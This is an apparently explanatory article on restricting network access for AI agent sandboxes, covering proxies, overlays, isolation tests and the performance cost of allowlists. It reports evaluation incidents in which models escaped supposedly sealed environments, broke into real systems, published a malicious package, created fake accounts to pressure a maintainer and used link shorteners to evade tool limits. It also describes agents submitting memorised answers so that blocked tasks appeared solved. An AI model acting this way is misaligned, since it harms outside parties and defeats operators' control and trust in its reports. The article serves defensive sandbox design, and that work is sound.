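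A strict follower of zero trust would answer that the machine should never have had that role. If the operator removes it, the metadata service has no credential to give and the agent can no longer use the file store. That leaves three services, one of which is the metadata service, now able only to describe its machine. The result is nearly as good as the egress policy's, but the operator has to find and change three services and a cloud role, possibly belonging to several teams. Whoever runs the sandbox can usually set its egress policy without involving those teams.

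The last row of the table is the best argument for adding the logins anyway. If the package proxy gives the agent a way around the egress policy, the logins keep the total at four instead of seven. This holds only if nobody has left the passwords where the agent can read them and the services have no flaw that lets a caller bypass the login.

### A token with too many rights

Suppose the default-deny policy stays in place, but the agent's read-only token is replaced with one that has full rights over the reporting database. The agent can still use the same two services, but its script can now change or delete every table in that database. The packet filter allows this because the connection still goes to 10.20.4.7 on port 5432, as it did when the script could only read. Only a narrower database account would prevent the damage.

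Requiring a login does not help here either, since the agent has a valid one. Rose and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials can still open the employee database. As a partial remedy, they suggest comparing each request with the caller's usual behaviour. If the employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, the system might raise an alert when the number passes 100. This would work less well for an agent that started an hour ago and has no usual behaviour, and a limit on the number of records opened could miss a script that deletes a table with a single command.

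Excessive rights can also extend the agent's reach. In PostgreSQL, a superuser, the account type with the most rights, can run programs on the database server. An agent with superuser rights could therefore send requests from that server. On the flat network, only logins would then keep it from using the cache, the dashboard and the queue's admin interface.

### Adding the key outside the sandbox

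Some designs, including V7's and Anthropic's, combine authentication and network restriction in a proxy that holds the keys. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) proposes such a proxy for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit there had found 12 keys in one agent's shell settings, including keys for GitHub and AWS. On two machines, every program could read the file that stored the agent's credentials.

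In Maiti's design, a request from the agent to GitHub works as follows.

1. The agent sends the request, without a key, to a sidecar over the pod's loopback interface.
2. The sidecar checks the destination, the size of the request and how often the agent has been calling.
3. It adds the GitHub key, forwards the request and returns the reply.

A Kubernetes policy also limits each pod to the destinations its job requires. Research agents can contact the model provider, GitHub and the project-management service Linear, while operations agents can contact the model provider and two messaging services.

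Maiti notes that an attacker who took over an agent could use the proxy but would not get the keys. How much the attacker could do with the proxy depends on its rules. In ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial for developers, the proxy adds the key to any request for a permitted host, whatever the path or method. ZenML advises restricting both.

In the tutorial's small demonstration, three containers share a Docker network, so the agent's container can contact a private wiki without going through the proxy. The wiki rejects the request because it lacks the token. The login is enough to keep this caller out of a service that checks every request. ZenML still advises moving the agent to its own network with egress rules and letting only the proxy reach the wiki.

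Kubernetes applies a network policy to the whole pod, so if the proxy runs in a sidecar, the agent's own code can connect to any destination the sidecar may contact, either without a key or with someone else's. Running the proxy in a separate pod avoids this. One agent in Maiti's fleet would also need much wider access than the rest. It audits the others, can log in to all nine machines, and has an allowlist that includes those machines and the cloud metadata address. Maiti acknowledges that it is the most valuable target in the fleet.

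The paper's abstract describes the whole design as deployed, but its comparison of versions lists the sidecar and the per-agent allowlists as a migration target. The March 2026 version filtered DNS lookups and logged outbound connections. The 90 days of operation that Maiti describes therefore did not test the combined design.

### Giving each agent its own view of the network

An overlay network is a virtual network that runs on top of an ordinary one. In a common arrangement that Rose and colleagues describe, software running alongside the caller requests access to a service from a controller. If the policy permits it, the controller sets up an encrypted channel to a gateway in front of the service and closes it when the work is done. A caller without permission may not even be able to discover that the service exists.

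Agyn, an open-source platform for running agents on Kubernetes, builds such a network with software called OpenZiti. It starts a separate pod for each user and task and issues the agent in it a new certificate (Benkovich and Valkov, *Agyn*, 2026). A service mesh, by contrast, gives the same identity to every pod that shares a service account. Agyn's policies determine which services each agent may contact, and the platform's own services use the certificate to identify the calling agent. By default, Agyn stops a pod after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity. The platform puts passwords for an agent's tools only in the containers that run those tools.

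In the eight-service example, the operator would permit the reporting database and the package proxy on the overlay, so the agent would see only those two there. But an overlay adds a route to a pod without removing the routes it already has. Benkovich and Valkov do not explain how Agyn closes the cluster's ordinary network, which is open by default. If it stayed open, a script could bypass the overlay and connect to the cache at its usual address, and the total would be seven again. An operator could close the ordinary network with a default-deny network policy beneath the overlay, or make every service refuse connections from outside the overlay, which again means changing each service.

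Agyn's tool servers also share a loopback interface with the agent, so code the agent writes could call them directly and benefit from the passwords they hold. Benkovich and Valkov list as unfinished work narrower rules about which connections an agent may open and wider coverage for the system that checks permissions above the network. They compare Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but report no security test.

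### An experiment with a compromised agent

Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) did run such a test in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, using their own system, Connexin, which lets several agents work together on clinical research. Two agents, a worker and a reviewer, each have a separate Docker network shared only with a relay. A gateway passes in work from outside. The relay checks every message against a list of permitted recipients and message types, and keeps a log.

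The researchers assumed that an attacker controlled the worker, and tried 12 attacks on two variants of the system, 100 times each. In the baseline, the worker had only its network connection, and the relay accepted any sender name given in a message. In the hardened variant, each agent had its own credential, the relay checked credentials and rejected repeated requests, and the containers had no route to the internet. Every attack produced the same result all 100 times.

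| What the compromised worker attempted | Baseline | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Connect directly to the reviewer or the gateway | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a message that the relay's rules forbid | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a message in the reviewer's name | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Repeat an earlier valid request | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Read the gateway's messages, or mark them as handled | Succeeded | Blocked |
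| Read the log | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Connect to the internet | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Send a message without a credential | Not applicable | Blocked |

In the baseline, separate networks stopped the worker from contacting the other components directly. They could not protect the relay, because the worker had to connect to it to do its job, and the attacks on messages and the log used that connection. The baseline log recorded all 100 forged messages as the reviewer's, so an investigator would have blamed the wrong agent. In the hardened variant, the log identified the worker every time.

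The internet connections failed because the researchers had removed the route, not because of the credentials. The change to the relay took about 80 lines of Python and added about a quarter of a millisecond to each message, so an operator of a similar system would save little by choosing only one of the two controls.

The study did not include a variant with credentials on a shared network, which would have tested the identity-first view more directly. Its attacker was a script, so the results show what a compromised agent could do, not what a model would choose to do. Alzahrani and Alaskar designed both the attacks and the defences, so the 1,200 blocked attempts are better evidence that they closed these gaps than that no others remain. They point out that one gap does remain, because a compromised worker can still put confidential data into a message it has permission to send.

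## How can an operator check that the restriction holds, and what does it cost?

Alzahrani and Alaskar confirmed that their hardened containers could not reach the internet by trying to connect from inside them. Many operators rely on the configuration instead. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests had run in environments that it and its testing partner wrongly believed were sealed.

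### Anthropic's unsealed test environments

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran the environments. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet.

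Anthropic started looking for incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents across six runs. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found more runs with internet access that the first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

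| Model | What led it to real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It could not abort its task | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website | Took credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of production data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A fictional document named a Python package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 real systems ran |
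| Internal research model | It could not reach its simulated target | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real |

In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed first, the models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and calling services that required no login. The two affected companies that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported that, in the same testing environment, one of its models attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. That model had also been told it had no internet access.

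Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it encountered was simulated. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it, and that the models were willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

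### Verifying isolation before every evaluation

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now follows these practices, and requires them of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards:

- By default, the sandbox may contact only the model's own API, and the keys for that API stay outside. Evaluators verify this configuration before every evaluation.
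- Before the first run, the model under test looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to escape. This takes place under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Evaluators confirm that the task is solvable.
- The prompt sets boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment that may be false.
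- A monitor watches the run as it happens, and ends it if the model goes beyond the permitted scope.

Asking a model to attack its own sandbox can reveal flaws that a fixed list of tests would miss, such as those in OpenAI's package proxy. But a failed escape is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a longer attempt or a later model might succeed.

Anthropic had also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. That did not protect evaluations on a partner's machines, where it did not control the network. When Anthropic checked recent evaluations in its own sandboxes, it found misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

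### When internet access is deliberate

A connection test would have found nothing wrong at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI had deliberately given agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how they could use the internet.

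Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) cites AISI's first report on the incident, which found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs AISI reviewed. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

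In the case AISI (2026) calls most severe, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet.

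AISI's agents needed to download tools, which does not require access to the whole internet. A decrypting proxy like Hawk's, which lets an agent copy a repository but not upload to one, would probably have blocked the malicious submission. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI now says that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

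Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of milder problems that occurred outside cybersecurity tests. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

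Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The shutdown covers even tests that Anthropic had deliberately given internet access so that it could grade Claude on real-world tasks. Rijo notes that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or in what share of runs they occurred.

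### Testing a policy from inside the sandbox

The most direct check is to attempt both forbidden and permitted connections from the place where the agent will run. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, do this in every new sandbox before the agent starts. They use three kinds of test:

1. *Direct tests* attempt a forbidden action, which should fail.
2. *Adversarial tests* try to get around the restriction, for example by using a numerical address, another port or a child process. These should fail too.
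3. *Enablement tests* attempt something that the policy permits, which should work.

If a required test gives the wrong result, the researchers discard the sandbox and create a new one. For the sales-report agent, a simple version might look like this:

```python
# Run inside the new sandbox, as the agent's user, before the agent starts.
import socket, sys

def connects(host, port):
    try:
        socket.create_connection((host, port), timeout=3).close()
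        return True
    except OSError:                  # refused, timed out, no route or no name
        return False

must_work = [
    ("sales-db.internal", 5432),
    ("package-proxy.packages.svc.cluster.local", 8080),
]
must_fail = [
    ("10.20.4.7", 22),               # another port on the database machine
    ("10.20.4.9", 6379),             # the cache
    ("169.254.169.254", 80),         # the metadata service
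    ("1.1.1.1", 443),                # the internet over IPv4
    ("2606:4700:4700::1111", 443),   # the internet over IPv6
]

wrong = [d for d in must_work if not connects(*d)]
wrong += [d for d in must_fail if connects(*d)]
if wrong:
    sys.exit(f"Do not start the agent: {wrong}")
```

The script exits with an error if any result is wrong. The agent's launcher, which runs outside the sandbox, must then stop. It should also stop if the script crashes or never returns a result. A more thorough script would also try to look up a forbidden domain name.

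Such a test can be misleading. A connection to the cache also fails if the cache is switched off, so a failure alone doesn't show that the policy blocked it. The operator can avoid this problem by running a small test server on the internal network and confirming from another machine that it responds. Some proxies accept every connection before deciding whether to pass it on, so a test behind one of them has to wait for a reply from the service itself.

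The test must also run under the same conditions as the agent. The firewall rule that Davidovich and colleagues use applies only to the agent's user account, so the same test run as the administrator would connect even if the agent could not. On a Cilium cluster, a test pod with different labels from the agent's could fall under a different policy.

The operator should repeat the test after every change to the policy, the network plugin, the cluster or the sandbox software. Testing each new sandbox covers most of these changes, but someone could change a firewall rule during a long run. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. During long runs, the operator could repeat the test from a second sandbox with the same settings.

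### Failures that are easy to miss

The table lists common reasons why a policy has no effect or leaves a gap, and a test that would reveal each.

| What goes wrong | Why the operator may not notice | A test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The network plugin does not enforce policies | Kubernetes still accepts and lists the policy | Any forbidden connection |
| The policy leaves out outbound traffic | It does block incoming connections | Any forbidden outbound connection |
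| The sandbox uses its host's network | The policy still appears in the cluster | A connection to a test server on the host's loopback |
| The firewall rules cover only IPv4 | Tests with IPv4 addresses fail as they should | A connection to an IPv6 address |
| A broader policy also permits all DNS lookups | The strict policy is written correctly | A lookup of a forbidden name |
| A permitted name leads to an internal address | The name belongs on the list | A permitted test name that points to an internal test server |
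| The sandbox program is missing, so commands run without it | The agent works normally | The same script, run through the agent's own command tool |
| A supplier and its customer misunderstand each other | Both believe the environment is sealed | The same script, run in the supplier's environment |

The last row describes Anthropic's case. The company wrote that carefully validating every path to the internet before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

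### Comparing the allowlist with the traffic

A test covers only the destinations that someone thought to include. The operator can find others by recording the sandbox's connections from outside and comparing them with the allowlist. Any successful connection to an unlisted destination means the policy has a gap. The operator can probably remove any listed destination that the agent never uses.

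Network logs do not depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A log of connections to Python's public registry would have shown that the sandbox was online.

AISI discovered its incident when security monitoring detected unusual data transfers over the network on 28 July, three days after the evaluation started. According to OpenAI, AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. The three days before detection show why monitoring that stops a run automatically is better than a log that someone reads later.

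### How restrictions affected 12 coding agents

Davidovich and colleagues also measured what restrictions cost. They tested 12 models, each with a fixed agent program, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming and system administration problems. Each model attempted each task three times under three policies:

- *Control* gave the agent administrator rights, a writable file system and unrestricted network access.
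- *Non-root* removed the administrator rights but changed little else.
- *NIST-derived high* also made most of the file system read-only, removed further privileges and restricted the network.

Under the strictest policy, all outbound traffic had to go through a proxy that permitted only 205 domains and the agent program's own provider. The researchers adapted the list, which includes package registries, code hosts and model providers, from the default for Claude Code's web version. The firewall blocked private addresses and the metadata service, and the proxy checked that permitted domain names did not resolve to either. The agents were not told about the restrictions and saw only ordinary errors when requests were blocked.

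Every model solved fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Both effects varied widely in size, as these four models show. The costs are for one attempt at each of the 89 tasks.

| Model | Success, control | Success, strictest | Cost, control | Cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | $46 | $59 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46 | $123 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | $114 | $138 |
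| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13 | $15 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose the most, by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by 21%. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models may be due to chance.

The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. Six required the agent to write to a part of the file system that the policy made read-only, and one needed a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the allowlist. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 tasks could be solved within the rules. The next table shows how runs on those tasks ended.

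| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in average success rate, lowering it by 5.6 points while the network was still open. The network limits, the read-only file system and the remaining privilege limits together lowered it by another 1.8 points. The study cannot separate the effects of those three, but the small combined drop suggests that restricting the network did little harm to the average success rate. The effect on cost was larger. On the 32 solvable tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the strictest policy, removing administrator rights raised average cost to 1.75 times the control level, and the strictest policy raised it to 2.59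 times.

A tight allowlist may reduce performance more than these figures suggest. The 205 allowed domains include all of github.com and every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where many companies and individuals store files. Some of the researchers' solutions depended on finding a blocked file at one of these addresses. Davidovich and colleagues measured only the effect on performance, not how well the policy would stop an attack.

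### What agents did when the network blocked them

The strictest policy blocked at least one action in about a third of the 2,051 runs that had complete records. Network refusals made up 90.5% of the 5,800 blocked actions, mainly because agents or their tools kept trying. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 of them, and one run had 171. Some of these attempts were probably automatic, since package installers retry a failed download by default.

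Agents seldom gave up. For a closer look, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy. In nearly every case, the added cost came from workarounds, such as compiling tools from source or finding substitute data. On one task, the success rate stayed at 84% while the median cost nearly tripled. On the other, the cost tripled and the success rate fell from 90% to 29%.

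When a download is blocked, the operator would often want the agent to look for another source. In one task, agents needed a statistics package for the R language. The proxy blocked the package's main download site in 31 of 36 runs, and agents then tried other sites until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu repository. The same persistence is dangerous if the next route an agent tries goes through a flawed service. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when a model had trouble reaching its simulated target.

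Anthropic later recreated that situation with a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these simulation results apply to real systems. Like OpenAI's unsolved tasks, they are still a reason to check that tasks are solvable.

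A blocked agent can also appear to succeed. In the task that needed a Hugging Face file, 13 runs passed because the agent submitted the exact expected number, although the policy blocked it from getting the data. In the run that the researchers describe, the agent had neither downloaded the file nor done the calculation, and may have remembered the answer from training. In ordinary work, an agent that cannot get a file might give the user a plausible guess, and there may be no known answer to check it against. An operator can reduce this risk by listing the permitted sites in the prompt and telling the agent to report missing data, though Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether this would help.

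### Maintenance, research and fewer interruptions

Someone also has to maintain the allowlist. The standard solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks used outside sites, on 30 domains. The general-purpose list of 205 domains included only nine of those. In all but one case, a permitted site offered an equivalent, so a missing domain usually meant that the agent had to use another source. An operator who adds every site that an agent requests will save the money spent on finding alternatives but gradually weaken the restriction. Keeping internal copies of packages avoids some of these requests, but someone has to update the copies, or agents will install old versions with known flaws.

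Operators can estimate much of the restriction's effect in advance. Where the standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8% and average cost rose by 14%. Where it did not, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could therefore run its existing build and test scripts in the restricted sandbox before giving the work to an agent. If a script fails because a tool is missing, adding the tool beforehand will usually be cheaper than having an agent work around the problem each time.

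Research on the open web is harder to accommodate, because nobody can list the useful sites beforehand. Blocking access makes some tasks impossible and tests of an agent's abilities less realistic. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risks. One compromise is to do the research in a separate sandbox that holds no company data and has no route to internal services. The operator would still have to look for planted instructions in anything passed from that sandbox to the agent that does the work.

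Restriction also saves people time, because a sandboxed agent asks for permission far less often, as Anthropic's staff found with Claude Code. But people then have fewer chances to stop a harmful command, so an operator who relies on the sandbox to reduce prompts has more reason to test it.
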